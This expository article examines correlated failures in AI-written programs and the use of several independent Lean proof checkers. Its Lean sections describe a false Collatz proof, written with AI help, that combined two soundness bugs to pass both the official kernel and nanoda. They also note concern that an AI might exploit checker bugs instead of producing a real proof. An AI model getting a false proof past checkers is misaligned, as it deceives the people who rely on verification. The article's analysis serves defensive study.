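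Ron and colleagues wrote the oracle themselves. The oracle is unlikely to contain an isolated slip, because 27 versions matched it on all one million inputs. But this agreement would not reveal a misunderstanding that the researchers shared with those versions. The angle conditions also show that a permitted method can count as a failure because of the choice of reference. If the reference had used the outside angle, the programs that used the inside angle would have failed instead.

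Each combination of harness, model and language produced only one program, and Ron and colleagues acknowledge that another run would probably give different failure counts. The experiment therefore can't show whether certain models always make the circle mistake or most models sometimes do. Some evidence suggests that models differ. On the reconstruction above, 18 of the 37 versions from the other harnesses contained the mistake, while none of the 11 from Codex did. Comparing any of those 18 with any Codex program would have exposed the mistake. But the 11 Codex programs came from at most five closely related models, so they are weaker evidence than 11 programs from unrelated models would be.

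The models may also have seen solutions before. Ron and Monperrus work at KTH, a university in Stockholm that uses the launch interceptor as a software engineering exercise. KTH's *Assignment #1* (2022) required every group of students to write the program on a development platform such as GitHub, where many projects are public. daDevBoat's *Decide* describes one public solution in Java, based on a version of the specification that Regehr and Monperrus adapted in 2016. Knight and Leveson's original specification has been in print since 1986.

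Such solutions could have helped the models write programs that never failed, but they could also have taught the models the circle mistake if enough students had made it. Ron and colleagues did not examine the models' training data, so their results fit two explanations. The models may have learned the shortcut from a common source, or each may have arrived at it independently because it is the obvious formula to try. The effect on a comparison of the programs is the same either way, but using models trained on different material would probably help only if the first explanation is correct.

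## Different models, same mistakes: measuring the effect of shared training

Nearly all the joint failures among the agents' launch-interceptor programs came from one mistake about circles. A single task cannot show how much a developer usually gains by changing the model, the programming language or the prompt. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) measured this on 224 programming-contest problems. Twelve models attempted each problem in Python, C++, Java, C and Rust, using three prompts: a plain instruction, a request to reason step by step, and a request for an unconventional solution. Five attempts at each combination produced about 200,000 programs.

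The problems came from a collection of 1,651. Nogueira and colleagues dropped those that most earlier AI-written programs had solved and those on which most had failed badly, because neither kind is much use for studying how failures overlap. They also dropped six problems with more than one valid output. Each remaining problem had ten ordinary tests and an average of about 21 edge cases, such as the largest input allowed. The right answers came from human-written solutions. The analysis included only the 59% of programs that passed three basic tests, and about two-thirds of those made no errors.

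The models included GPT-OSS 120B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, but also much weaker ones, and none of the largest models of the time.

### Failures on the same tests

Suppose two programs each fail three of ten tests. If the failures fell at random, the programs would share 3 × 3 / 10 = 0.9 of them on average, with a standard deviation of 0.7. Nogueira and colleagues' overlap score, Z, is the number of standard deviations by which the real overlap exceeds this expectation:

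Z = (shared failures − FᵢFⱼ/T) / standard deviation,

where Fᵢ and Fⱼ are the two programs' failure counts and T is the number of tests. If the programs share all three failures, Z is (3 − 0.9) / 0.7 = 3. If they share none, it is about −1.3. The score takes each program's failure count as given, so two bad programs do not appear correlated merely because both fail often.

Among programs that failed at least one test, the average score was 2.04 on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases. Nogueira and colleagues conclude that failures coincide more on edge cases, but the two scores are not directly comparable because the maximum score rises with the number of tests. With T tests, two programs that fail exactly the same ones score √(T − 1), which is 3 for the ten ordinary tests and about 4.4 for the 21 edge cases. Dividing by this maximum gives the error correlation, roughly 0.68 for ordinary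 tests and 0.77 for edge cases. If the three screening tests were among the ten, only seven remained for the comparison, and the correlation for ordinary tests would be about 0.83. The overlap is large with either count, but it may not be larger on edge cases.

On ordinary tests, two programs by different models scored 0.36 lower than two by the same model. Changing the prompt lowered the score by only 0.03. Two Python programs scored 2.34 on average, while a Python program paired with a Java program scored 1.88.

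The choice of models in the pair mattered more. The pair of GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.80, while the pair of Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-Coder-V2, two of the weaker models, scored 2.40.

Code similarity is a poor guide to how much programs' failures overlap. By a standard measure of similarity, Python programs resembled each other less than C, C++ or Java programs did, but their failures overlapped more than those in any other language.

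### How much of the possible gain a vote achieves

Nogueira and colleagues also formed groups of three and five programs and took majority votes. A program or a group counted as correct only if it passed every test. They then divided the improvement from voting by the improvement voting would have produced if the programs had failed independently. They call this ratio redundancy effectiveness, though "realised gain" is a plainer name.

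For example, three programs might each fail one of ten tests, so that none is correct alone. If their failures were independent, the majority would pass a given test with probability 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972, and all ten with probability 0.972¹⁰, or 75%. If the majority passes all ten tests in only 32% of many such groups, the realised gain is 0.32 / 0.75, or 0.43.

That was the average result for groups of three:

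| Programs in the group | Realised gain, three versions | Realised gain, five versions |
|---|---|---|
| All groups | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| From one model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| From more than one model | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| In one language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| In more than one language | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| From one prompt | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| From more than one prompt | 0.44 | 0.44 |

The improvement was small in absolute terms. Average reliability across problems rose from 0.88 for single programs to 0.90 for groups of three and 0.91 for groups of five.

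Groups from a single model were more reliable after voting (0.92 and 0.94) because strong models had more programs admitted and so supplied more of those groups. Those groups started out more reliable and gained little, so the result does not contradict the table. All twelve models had a higher realised gain in mixed groups of three than in groups of their own programs.

GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the pair with the least overlap, achieved 0.59 of the possible gain with three versions and 0.69 with five. But even the most reliable mixture, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1 mini, had a reliability of 0.97, slightly below the 0.98 of GPT-OSS alone. A developer who wants one answer in operation would have done better to use GPT-OSS without a vote. A tester still needs a second program to compare against.

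### Different failures with one cause

Nogueira and colleagues read about 650 partly correct programs for 15 of the problems to find out why they failed. One problem asks whether values on a grid are connected, which depends on their positions. The 34 faulty programs for this problem failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying fault. They used overall quantities such as the grid's dimensions, so they could not distinguish between grids of the same size with different layouts. Half of the 34 came from two models, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2.

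On other problems, the programs failed identically. On one problem, many programs ran a loop where a direct formula would have worked, and timed out on the same large inputs. Four models wrote 209 of the 254 programs that timed out, and the strongest models wrote none. On another problem, programs reserved too much memory and crashed.

Nogueira and colleagues say that the varied patterns create an "illusion of diversity". This is a fair warning to anyone hoping that different models reason differently, but the variety helps testers. If two programs share a misconception but fail on different inputs, their outputs will disagree, and investigating the disagreement can expose the misconception. The identical failures in these examples are also less troubling than they look, because testers can see a crash or a timeout without comparing programs. The study recorded only whether each program passed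 each test, not whether wrong outputs matched, so its overlap figures are an upper limit on silent failures.

*Unreliable in Practice?* (2026) classified 86,726 programs, written by seven models, that did not compile or failed while running. It found that the types of error varied strongly between models and languages. This does not show that the models' failures are more diverse, because two programs can fail on the same input with different types of error. These errors, too, can be detected without a second program.

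### Human programs as partners

Another July 2026 study, *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues), compared AI programs with human ones from before language models were in common use. The researchers took three old contest tasks for which thousands of people had submitted solutions, and had 14 models write programs for them in C, C++, Java and Pascal.

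They counted a pair as failing only when both programs failed on the same input, and divided the average failure rate of single programs by that of pairs. An improvement factor of 100 means that the second program shares 1% of the first one's failures, so comparing the two would expose at least the other 99%. To compare pools of equal quality, they removed the worst programs until the average failure rates matched. The tasks *3n+1* and *Factovisors* gave these factors:

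| Task and failure rate of single programs | Human–human | AI–AI | Human–AI | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *3n+1*, 1 in 10,000 | 168 | 3,344 | 6,342 | 10,000 |
| *Factovisors*, 1 in 100,000 | 212 | 119 | 407 | 100,000 |

Mixed pairs did best on both tasks. On the third task, *Factors and Factorials*, human pairs did better than AI pairs, with factors of 2,093 and 1,206 respectively at a failure rate of 1 in 100,000.

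We can learn little about diversity from the last two numbers. These improvement factors almost exactly match the number of flawless programs in each pool for that task, 2,091 in the human pool and 1,205 in the AI pool. The calculation gives this result if only one or two faulty programs remain in the pool and a program can be paired with itself. A faulty program then shares failures only with itself, so the factor equals the number of programs in the pool. The human pairs scored higher because more people had written flawless programs.

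Self-pairing also exaggerates the advantage of mixed pairs, because a program can be paired with itself in a human–human or AI–AI pair but not in a mixed one. A rough correction based on the published pool sizes raises the human–human factor for *Factovisors* from 212 to about 340, and the AI–AI factor for *3n+1* from 3,344 to at most about 4,700. Mixed pairs still do better after this correction, but by less than a factor of two.

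The test results for *3n+1* suggest why a human and an AI program can complement each other. The task uses this rule: halve a number if it is even, triple it and add one if it is odd, and repeat until it reaches 1. Given two numbers i and j, the program must find the longest sequence that starts from a number between them. On 3,725 of the 5,000 tests, about 43% of the human programs failed, and the open models that Almeida and colleagues ran themselves also did badly. Programs from commercial models failed on only about 2.5%. The tests covered every i from 1 to 100 and every j from 1 to 50, and i is larger than j in exactly 3,725 of these combinations. Many authors evidently assumed that the smaller number would come first.

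Two programs that make this assumption may well return the same wrong answer, so it is valuable to compare against a program that avoids it. But the commercial models may have avoided it because the task and its solutions have been online for years, which Almeida and colleagues acknowledge. Shared training material can spread right answers as well as wrong ones, so the advantage might be smaller on a new specification.

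Some of the study's factors are too high to take at face value. Pairs of a human program and one from an open model reached a factor of 2.9 million on *3n+1*, about 30 times what independence would give, and Almeida and colleagues call this value deceptive. They are less cautious in concluding that changing the programming language greatly increases diversity. Pairing an AI program in C++ with one in Java gave a factor of 44,378, more than twice what independence would give, but this result also depends on very few failures because the failure rates are so low.

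Studies with more faulty programs to compare found a much smaller effect. In Nogueira and colleagues' groups of three, mixing languages raised the realised gain from 0.37 to 0.44. In the launch-interceptor experiment by Ron and colleagues, 63% of pairs of faulty programs in the same language failed on identical inputs, compared with 55% of pairs in different languages.

### Models that answer questions

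Most other evidence on shared errors comes from models answering questions, not writing code. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. On a separate leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

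Unlike the two studies of code, this one measured whether wrong answers matched. The 60% figure does not apply to code, though, because a program can usually return far more than three wrong outputs.

Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers 2 to 7 percentage points more often. More accurate models also agreed more, even across companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models. They compared each model only with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and subtracted the agreement that accuracy alone would produce.

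Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite for code, where the failures of stronger models overlapped less with those of other models. Both results can be true. The weaker models in their study shared basic faults, such as slow loops, that the stronger ones avoided. On multiple-choice questions, accurate models may make most of their few errors where one wrong option is especially tempting. The answer key may also be wrong for some questions, and models that answer those correctly will appear to make the same mistake.

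*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports error correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions. Part of this correlation comes from measuring error as the forecast minus the outcome. Two forecasters who answered "50%" to every question would have an error correlation of 1, even if neither had learned anything from the other or from a common source.

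### Why lower correlation may barely help

Gorbett and colleagues tested whether models from different families, such as Llama and Qwen, check each other better than models from the same family. They gave 15 open models true and false claims and used a simple classifier on each model's internal activity to decide whether the model treated a claim as true. Across all pairs, choosing models from different families cut the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%.

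The joint-failure formula explains this, because only one of its two terms depends on correlation. The other is the product of the error rates, which a change of family leaves alone unless the new model is more accurate. For the three families with more than one model in the study, the terms were as follows:

| | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Error correlation | 0.36 | 0.30 |
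| Product of the error rates | 4.9% | 5.1% |
| Correlation term | 4.9% | 3.8% |
| Both accept a false claim | 9.8% | 8.9% |

This small gain disappeared with a second kind of classifier and was no longer statistically significant when the paired models were similar in size. Individual pairs varied far more, from 0.5% to 29%.

Correlation accounts for a larger share of joint failures when programs are reliable. These models were wrong about a fifth of the time, so chance alone produced many joint errors. For two programs that each fail on one input in a thousand, nearly all joint failures come from the correlation term, and cutting the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 would reduce them from 361 to 261 per million inputs. That 28% reduction is worthwhile, but the remaining failures are still 261 times the number expected under independence.

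A tester with many versions needs to know how often all of them fail together, which can't be determined from correlations between pairs. Suppose there are four equally common kinds of question and three models. All three models fail on the first kind, and exactly one fails on each of the others, a different one each time. Each model is wrong half the time, and each pair is wrong together a quarter of the time, as they would be if their failures were independent. Now suppose no model fails on the first kind, and a different pair fails on each of the others. The error rates and pairwise overlaps are the same, but the three models never all fail together.

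*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) therefore recommends measuring joint failure directly. On MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, a group of 17 models all failed on the same 5.2% of the questions. Another group of 52 models answered 130 graduate-level science questions, and every question got a correct answer from at least one model. The subject and the size of the group may each explain part of this difference, because each added model is another chance of a right answer.

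### Which causes the studies can separate

Models may fail on the same inputs because they share weights, because one was trained on another's outputs (distillation), because they were trained on the same documents, or because some inputs are hard for anyone.

Researchers can isolate the effect of shared weights most easily, by comparing programs from one model with programs from several. In Nogueira and colleagues' study, groups of three programs from one model achieved 0.27 of the possible gain, while mixed-model groups achieved 0.44. Mixing models therefore removed about a quarter of the shortfall from independence.

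Distillation is harder to rule out. Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers to limit its influence, but a developer can also train on a competitor's outputs. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. They know of no publicly stated relationship between the two. A match that close suggests some connection, and a tester who picked these models because they came from different developers would have gained almost nothing.

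Shared training data could plausibly lead different models to make the same mistakes. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) notes that models repeat factual errors from the text they learn from, and that later training removes some of them. Almeida and colleagues suspect that code models inherit biases from sites such as GitHub and Stack Overflow. But none of these studies directly tested this by training similar models on separate material and comparing their mistakes.

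Comparing models' programs with human ones partly tests whether the input itself is hard. People made the *3n+1* mistake long before language models existed, so it can happen without any model's training data. But a model could still have copied the mistake from their programs. In Goel and colleagues' data, models were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty does not explain why more capable models make more similar mistakes. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, and using a different architecture, Mamba, did not seem to be enough to increase diversity.

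So the evidence shows that separate weights help, but it cannot divide the remaining overlap among distillation, common data and difficulty.

### Attempts to make versions differ

Choosing models by their measured overlap looks more promising than choosing them by company or family. The GPT-OSS and Gemini pair had a realised gain of 0.59, well above the average of 0.44 for mixed groups. But Nogueira and colleagues identified it as the best of 66 pairs on the same problems they used to measure its gain, so part of its lead may be luck. A developer would have to re-test the pair on new tasks.

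Asking for an unconventional solution had almost no effect on which tests the programs failed, and slightly fewer programs were correct (38%, compared with 40% for the plain instruction). This is a weak test of Littlewood and Miller's idea of forcing versions to use different methods, since a model told to be creative can still choose the usual algorithm. Dai and colleagues forced a change of algorithm by having a model solve a problem both forwards and backwards, and this improved the choice of programs.

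Raising the temperature made AI programs fail more independently of each other in two of Almeida and colleagues' three tasks, but it also nearly halved the number of valid programs for *Factovisors*, from 3,723 to 1,964. It made no difference when an AI program was paired with a human one. On *3n+1*, before they removed any of the weaker programs, the improvement factor for these mixed pairs stayed at about 2.34, which means that the human program shared 43% of the AI program's failures. That matches the share of human programs that fail when the larger number comes first. Temperature probably changed how often AI programs made this mistake, but not how often human programs did.

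None of these studies tested whether giving the models differently written specifications would help. Hickey argues that building each version for a different platform adds diversity, because the versions must draw the screen and store data differently, but does not measure the effect on failures.

Some kinds of diversity protect only against particular faults. *Galápagos* (Ron, Gaspar and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that uses a language model to rewrite a C function in different ways and keeps only the versions that a checker can prove equivalent to the original. The tool produced 234 such versions of 30 functions. Running several versions together can protect against a compiler that mistranslates one of them, but it cannot reveal a mistake in the original function, because every version must reproduce that mistake.

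The evidence is best for human-written versions, though it comes from small contest tasks and old submissions. Such versions may also be getting harder to obtain. Almeida and colleagues point out that programmers increasingly write code with AI assistance, so a new "human" version could share a model's mistakes with the program it is meant to check.

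## Lean proof checkers: agreement under deliberate attack

Most of the comparisons so far used random inputs or inputs from ordinary use. Proof checkers also face inputs designed to fool them.

Lean is a programming language in which people write mathematical proofs for a computer to check. A small component called the kernel decides whether a proof is valid. The rest of Lean can contain mistakes without much harm, because the kernel should reject any bad proof that results. But if a bug in the kernel lets it accept a proof of one false statement, people can use that statement to prove anything, since everything follows from a contradiction. Such a bug is called a soundness bug.

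Lean's developers therefore advise users to export an important proof to a file and run other checkers on it. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026), written by one of the developers, explains the hope that a bug in one checker will not be in another. N-version programming rests on the same hope, but Lean's users do not take a vote. If one checker rejects a proof, they find out why before they trust it, so a false proof gets through only if every checker accepts it. This resembles the pair in Bishop's comparison that shuts down when its outputs differ.

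### What a checker does

Every expression in Lean has a type. For example, the number 5 has the type "natural number". A statement such as 2 + 2 = 4 is also a type, and a proof of the statement is an expression of that type. To check a proof, which can be a very large expression, the kernel works out its type and confirms that it matches the statement. Along the way it has to decide whether two expressions count as the same, as 2 + 2 and 4 do, and whether each newly defined type obeys Lean's rules.

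The exported file includes all of this explicitly. In Breitner's discussion thread *Lean Kernel Arena* (2026), one user reports that a one-line theorem about adding 1 to a number takes 572 lines in the export. The file contains no code to run, so a malicious program hidden in the proof's source cannot interfere with a checker that reads only the export. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to writing a checker, calls the task "not an afternoon project" but within reach of amateurs.

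Two external checkers were well established by 2026. Chris Bailey wrote nanoda in Rust, and Mario Carneiro wrote lean4lean in Lean. *Lean4Lean* (2024) explains why Lean needed new external checkers. Those written for Lean 3 did not work with Lean 4. Lean 4's kernel had also gained several features for speed, and some soundness bugs had come in with them.

One of these features is arithmetic on large numbers. In Lean's logic, a natural number is either zero or the successor of another number, so a million is zero with the successor operation applied a million times. The kernel uses ordinary computer arithmetic to avoid building such long expressions. If this arithmetic is wrong for even one pair of numbers, the kernel accepts a false equation. The kernel had an arithmetic bug in 2022 that nanoda did not share, so nanoda would have rejected a proof that exploited it.

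### Two unrelated bugs in one false proof

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, written with the help of an AI model. The conjecture is that the *3n+1* procedure from the previous section reaches 1 from every starting number. The proof was invalid, but the official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda both accepted it.

*Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, by skybrian, quotes at length from the main account, a post-mortem by Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura. The kernel's bug concerned nested types, which are defined using other types that contain them. For instance, a tree can be defined as a node with a list of smaller trees. To check this definition, the kernel replaces the list with a special-purpose copy that holds only trees.

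Some types also carry a label that none of their contents use. For example, a sum of money might be a plain number labelled with a currency. When the kernel made its copy of such a type, the unused label disappeared, and the kernel never checked whether the label was valid. Somebody could use an invalid expression as the label and prove a contradiction from it.

nanoda did check the label. But it had a bug in a different place, its handling of projections, which are expressions that take one component out of a record. Each projection names the type of record it applies to, and nanoda did not verify this name. The false proof put an invalid projection in the position that the kernel skipped. The kernel never looked at the projection, and nanoda looked at it and wrongly accepted it.

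Kiran Gopinathan reduced the proof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the kernel bug on 28 July. Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour, and a new release the same day made the kernel check the labels. The nanoda bug, which Jeremy Chen had reported earlier, had been fixed a week before, so the current version of nanoda would have rejected the proof. Lean (2026) advised users who might receive malicious proofs to update both Lean and nanoda.

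lean4lean could not have served as a third, independent witness. Its code for defining types is a port of the official kernel's, so it had the kernel's bug too. Lean Kernel Arena's page *Checker "lean4lean"* states that the whole program derives from the kernel and is "not really an independent implementation".

The false proof seems to have been a demonstration, not an attempt to deceive mathematicians. According to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, Kumar used the bug "cheekily" in launching a company whose product relies on Candle, a proof checker with its own correctness proof. Anyone who reviewed the disproof, including the AI model Claude, could see that it cheated. The post predicts that within a year a false proof will survive review by both people and AI. Isabelle and many other proof assistants have had such bugs too, according to *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a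 Machine Logic blog post about the incident.

### Random inputs and chosen ones

Comparing the two checkers could have revealed either bug on its own. A definition with an invalid label of some other kind would have passed the kernel and failed in nanoda, and an invalid projection in a normal position would have done the reverse. Both checkers were wrong only when an input triggered both bugs.

Suppose two checkers have one bug each, and each bug affects one in 10,000 randomly generated malformed proofs. If the bugs are unrelated, the checkers disagree on about two inputs in 10,000, so a tester needs about 15,000 inputs for a 95% chance of seeing a disagreement. Only one input in 100 million triggers both bugs, and the tester would need about 300 million inputs for the same chance of finding one. The tester would almost certainly have repaired both checkers long before then.

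These rates overstate how easily a tester would find the kernel's bug. A generator that wrote ordinary Lean code would never have triggered it, because the part of Lean that reads source code checks the labels itself. Only a program that sends a definition directly to the kernel can trigger the bug.

An attacker chooses inputs deliberately and needs only one on which both programs fail. Such an input may be easy to construct even if the programs fail together on only one random input in 100 million. Faults are easy to combine in a proof because its author chooses every expression. Once somebody knew of a place that the kernel did not check and a kind of expression that nanoda handled incorrectly, they only had to put that expression in that place.

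De Moura concludes that checking with an independent program still works, since the false proof needed two separate bugs. That is true, but the nanoda bug was already public, so anyone targeting an old copy of nanoda had only one new bug to find. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the nanoda report. Breitner suggests another explanation, that AI models had become strong enough to find such bugs.

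More checkers make an attack harder if their bugs are unrelated. If an attacker has a 10% chance of finding a usable bug in each checker, and the bugs can be combined, three checkers reduce the chance of success to one in 1,000. A port adds no protection against a bug in the code it copied, and an outdated checker adds little because anyone can look up its bugs.

Breitner writes that people found very few soundness bugs in Lean until AI models became good at looking for them in 2026. Six days before the Collatz fix, Lean's release notes for version 4.32.1 described a different kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A malicious program could exploit that bug only by running in the same process as the kernel, so the bug could not affect a checker reading an exported file. In September, the notes for version 4.34.0 listed three more soundness bugs, all found by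 using AI to try to break the kernel. Attackers can search for bugs the same way and may not report the ones they find.

### One bug that two checkers shared

nanoda also accepted a false proof based on a single kernel bug, which Lean's release notes describe. Lean treats all proofs of the same statement as interchangeable, so a checker must not let anyone take data out of a proof. Suppose one proof of a statement contained the number 0 and another contained 1. Because the two proofs count as equal, their contents would have to be equal as well, which gives 0 = 1.

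The kernel guards against this by checking whether an expression's type is a statement before allowing a projection. But if it could not simplify the type far enough to tell, it treated the type as not being a statement and allowed the projection, when it should have reported an error. Getting the false proof past nanoda did not require combining unrelated faults.

Lean's developers believe that lean4lean did not have this bug, even though lean4lean, unlike nanoda, derives from the official kernel. A checker's ancestry is only a rough guide to which mistakes it contains, because a port can differ from the original and separate authors can take the same shortcut.

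### The Lean Kernel Arena

The Lean Kernel Arena, a website that Breitner announced in January 2026, runs many checkers on the same exported proofs and publishes every verdict. It had five checkers in February and 36 in late November. The checkers are written in languages including Haskell, Java, COBOL, Fortran, assembly language and the typesetting language TeX. The site's page *Checker "evmlean"* describes one that runs on Ethereum's virtual machine.

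The November tests consist of 150 valid proofs, 97 invalid ones and 30 corner cases without an agreed answer. A checker may decline a test that uses a feature it does not support. The largest valid test is Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, which took the official kernel 34 minutes of processor time and the fastest checker about one minute.

Eleven checkers gave the right verdict on all 247 tests with an agreed answer. Accepting an invalid proof is the more serious mistake, and 27 checkers never made it. The other nine made it 29 times in total, on only 14 of the 97 invalid proofs. In one case, six of the nine accepted the same invalid proof.

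If the nine checkers had failed independently at their observed rates, there would have been about 3.7 cases of two checkers accepting the same invalid proof, counting each pair separately, but there were 29. Some of the nine are clearly related, such as nanoclo and nanoclo-fortran, but leaving out pairs with a shared name still gives 23 cases, compared with an expected 3.4. The comparison exaggerates how alike the checkers are, because people wrote many of the tests to probe details that checkers get wrong.

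Of the 27 other checkers, 25 rejected all 14 of these proofs, so comparison with any of the 25 would have exposed every mistake. The remaining two declined some of the 14 or ran out of time on them. But a perfect score shows mainly that a checker lacks known bugs, and an attacker would look for a new one. The tests are public, and checker authors use them to find and fix faults. In January, for example, nanoda accepted theorems whose "statement" was not a statement. Breitner acknowledged that nobody could derive a contradiction from this, but Bailey soon added the missing check.

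### When there is no right answer

The 36 checkers are least consistent on the corner cases. On 25 of the 30, at least one checker accepted the proof and at least one rejected it. Four of them give an idea of the pattern:

| Corner case | Accepted | Rejected | No verdict | Official kernel, release | Official kernel, test version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eta-ctor | 11 | 24 | 1 | rejects | accepts |
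| subject-reduction-redex | 24 | 10 | 2 | accepts | rejects |
| imax-right-successor | 25 | 11 | 0 | rejects | rejects |
| large-elim-maybe-prop | 4 | 31 | 1 | rejects | rejects |

Ten of the 30 have names beginning with "eta", the usual name for a family of rules about when two expressions count as the same. One such rule makes a record equal to a new record built from its own components. Checkers can apply this rule more or less widely without accepting anything false.

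The third case, judging by its name, is about universe levels, the numbers Lean uses to rank types and avoid paradoxes. The function imax(u, v) is 0 if v is 0, and otherwise the larger of u and v. If v is the successor of another number, it can't be 0, so imax(u, v) is the larger of the two. Most checkers apply this rule, but the official kernel apparently does not. It may therefore reject a correct proof, which is inconvenient but harmless.

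So a split means that nobody has settled what a checker should do, not that either side has a bug. In January Breitner wrote that checkers had "not much more to rely on for a specification than the official kernel". In February he asked whether the specification was simply that kernel, including its failures to accept some valid proofs. The official kernel is thus a reference implementation that keeps changing. The November release and a test version from the same month gave opposite verdicts on seven corner cases. On two more, the release ran out of time and the test version accepted the proof.

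A checker's author then has an incentive to copy the official kernel's behavior even where it is accidental, much as JavaScript engines copy each other. The Arena reduces this incentive by leaving the corner cases out of its scores. Lean's developers have also been simplifying Lean's logic so that there is less to get wrong.

### How many of the 36 are separate

The Arena publishes no count of ports, forks or AI-written checkers. Its main table lists each checker's language and version, but not where the code came from. Seventeen of the 36 checkers fall into seven groups that each share a name, such as tenet, tenet-hs and tenet-jvm, or the two versions of the official kernel. If each group is one project, the 36 checkers come from at most 26 separate projects.

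The descriptions of individual checkers show whether a few of them were written independently. lean4lean is a port. According to Lean Kernel Arena's page *Checker "kiota"*, kiota's author wrote it from scratch, and it is "Not a nanoda fork". Lean Kernel Arena's page *Checker "sonanoda"* describes sonanoda as a fork of nanoda, but sonanoda was no longer in the table by November.

AI involvement is harder to establish. Breitner used a channel for AI-authored projects to announce a tool that simplifies type definitions, and the checker ind-models appears to use that tool. Lean Kernel Arena's page *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"* describes a checker written in Vow, a language designed for AI agents, which suggests but does not prove that an agent wrote the checker. Checkers written by AI might share faults because the models learned from the same code.

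The corner cases also help show which checkers are related, because there is no agreed answer for all of them to match. nanobruijn and nanoda gave the same verdict on all 30, and both ran out of time on the same two. con-leche, con-ron, con-ron-stream and con-agua also matched each other on all 30, and only they accepted large-elim-maybe-prop. Such matches suggest a common origin, or at least a common design, so a user choosing a second checker would do better to pick one that differs from the first.

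### Checking the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a correct 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written with AI. Nobody could have read it in time to judge it, and some people already worried that an AI model might exploit a bug in a proof checker instead of finding a real proof.

Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded these results by 22:05 UTC that evening:

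| Checker | What it checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | 175,187 modules, one at a time | accepted all |
| nanoda | the full export | accepted, in 28 minutes on 80 threads |
| con-leche | the full export | accepted, in just over 3 minutes on 64 threads |
| lean4lean | 175,187 modules, one at a time | accepted all |
| Official kernel | the full export | still running |
| Older con-leche and con-ron | the full export | declined |

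lean4lean reached its default step limit on five modules and accepted them after Sutherland raised the limit. The older versions of con-leche and con-ron declined the proof because they did not support one of the types it defines, not because they found a mistake. According to the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the official kernel, con-ron and several checkers by outside authors had also accepted the export by the next day.

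Sutherland also confirmed that the proof assumes only Lean's three standard axioms. This check is needed because a proof that includes its conclusion as an axiom could pass every checker.

Agreement among checkers cannot show, however, that a theorem means what it is supposed to mean. The Riemann hypothesis is that every point at which the zeta function equals zero has real part ½, apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on. If somebody defined zeta as a function that always equals 1, there would be no such points, and the "hypothesis" would be trivially true. All 36 checkers would be right to accept the proof, but it would not prove the Riemann hypothesis.

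For this reason, Rute (2025) had argued that a tool should compare the theorem in an untrusted proof with a separately written reference statement. Lean's *Comparator* does this. For Alpöge's proof, the community wrote a file that states the theorem using only Mathlib's definitions, with a placeholder for the proof. Comparator and con-leche, which has its own comparison mode, both confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly the one in the file. Sutherland had also checked that the Mathlib files used in the proof were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones.

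Even when two programs agree that two statements match, a person must still judge whether the statement is the right one. Experts in Lean and number theory had carefully vetted Mathlib's definition, which excludes the point 1. The exclusion looks odd on paper because zeta has no value there in ordinary mathematics, but Lean requires every function to have one.

### Checkers with a proof of their own

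Breitner welcomed the growing number of checkers but thought "the real fix" was a verified checker, one with a proof that it never accepts a false statement. con-leche and con-ron have such proofs. Comparing programs checks only the inputs that users have tried, whereas a correctness proof covers every possible input, including any an attacker would choose.

Such a proof can also rule out a fault that all the checkers might share even if none has a programming error. They all implement the same logic, so if that logic were inconsistent, every correct checker would accept a proof of a contradiction. Some people had worried about Lean's rules for nested types in particular, though Breitner thought the concern exaggerated and expected mistakes in the complicated code instead. The proof for con-leche covers both possibilities, because it shows that whatever the checker accepts is true if standard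 set theory is consistent.

On 30 July 2026, two days after the Collatz fix, Breitner asked Claude to modify nanoda so that it would justify each step as it ran. He tried this before a verified checker because the theory needed to verify one was still incomplete, although Carneiro had been working for years to verify lean4lean. Whenever the modified nanoda simplified an expression, for example, it had to prove in set theory that the old and new expressions had the same meaning. This would have guaranteed each proof it accepted, but not the program as a whole. After a few weeks it could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the extra work made it too slow for practical use, and Breitner abandoned it.

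con-leche is written and verified in Lean, so its users have to trust a Lean proof before they can trust con-leche. This circularity matters less because the proof is fixed and many other programs can check it. The Arena's valid tests include an export of con-leche, presumably with its correctness proof. Of the 36 checkers, 27 accepted it, two wrongly rejected it, and the others declined it or did not finish. Users therefore still depend on agreement among checkers, but only for this one proof instead of every proof that con-leche will check.

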